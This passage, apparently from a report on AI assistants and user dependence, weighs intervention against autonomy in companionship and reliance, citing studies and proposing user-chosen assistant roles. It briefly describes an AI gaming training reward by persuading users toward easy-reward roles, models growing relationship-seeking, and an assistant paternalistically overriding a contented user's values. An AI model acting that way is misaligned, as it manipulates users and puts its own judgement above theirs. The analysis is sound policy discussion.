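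The best argument for intervening is that an assistant that serves only a user's immediate wishes neglects longer-term goals the user already has. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone can enjoy smoking and still despise the habit. They also describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Each time, the assistant can reasonably suggest that the other person is probably busy, but over several weeks these answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. A good mentor would eventually raise the subject, and the user might be grateful.

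Defenders of intervention can also argue that leaving the assistant alone is not neutral. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) analysed 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. When users choose companionship from these systems, developers have therefore already influenced how appealing it is.

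The opposing argument is that adults are entitled to decide whom to rely on and what company to keep. Even Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference or the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. Someone with satellite navigation, for example, does not need to know how to steer by the stars. If a person has considered the alternatives and prefers to let an assistant plan their week, a penalty on dependence would replace their judgement with the developer's.

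Companionship is a harder case, but many people value it. In the same study of steering vectors, 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of that group had used general-purpose assistants. A broad penalty on warmth would affect all these people, although OpenAI found the signs of attachment it counted in only 0.15% of its weekly users.

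*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts from an online community of people with AI companions. No harm appeared in 71.0% of the posts, 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction, and only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships. People who post in the community are probably happier with their companions than those who have left it, and some may not notice or admit harm. Taking a companion away can also hurt users, and one compared it to the death of a good friend.

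The evidence of harm is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI companions mixed and finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. Overriding a choice that someone clearly values is hard to justify when it may not be harming them.

That objection is weaker in severe cases. Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before autonomy in an acute crisis. Someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts has not freely chosen to have that belief confirmed. For a lonely but otherwise healthy adult who talks to an assistant each evening, the case for intervention depends on evidence that researchers do not yet have.

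Both sides could accept Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, which compares a person's actions with their own values. By this standard, an assistant does harm if it encourages a dependence that the user would reject on reflection, or if it substitutes its own values for the user's, even when the aim is to help. A model that lectured a contented user into giving up a companion could therefore count as disempowering. The developer still has to find out what the user would endorse, which a transcript often doesn't show.

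### User-set goals and consent

One compromise is to ask users in advance what kind of help they want. Anderson and colleagues propose that assistants offer three roles: a *concierge* that does what the user asks, a *collaborator* that thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* that challenges them. Their well-being mode, described earlier, would be optional. When the assistant disagreed with the user, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Providers would disclose what each mode optimizes for.

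Letting users choose the model's role lets the developer set different penalties for different people. A student who chooses a coach to learn algebra has effectively asked for a penalty on worked solutions. Someone who only needs the answer could choose the concierge, and the penalty would not apply. The developer should let users set the role outside the conversation. Otherwise, training might favour a model that persuades them to choose whichever role makes high rewards easiest to get.

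The assistant could also respond to warning signs in stages. Anderson and colleagues suggest that if a user asked for the same reassurance every night, the assistant could first mention the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode, then suggest outside support only if the signs became more serious. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose occasional check-ins, along with comparisons of different models' values so that people know what they are choosing.

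These proposals reduce paternalism without removing it. Most people keep the default settings, so the developer still decides what most users receive. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people, and want providers to audit both. The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to choose one. A user might choose the concierge while well and depend on it heavily a year later, so the developer should occasionally ask users whether their choice still suits them.

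Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If the user with the quarrel prefers to hear that they were right, some of the harm falls on the friend, who didn't agree to it. Similarly, every couple might willingly accept a recommendation to buy a home, but the resulting rise in prices would also affect people who never used the assistant.
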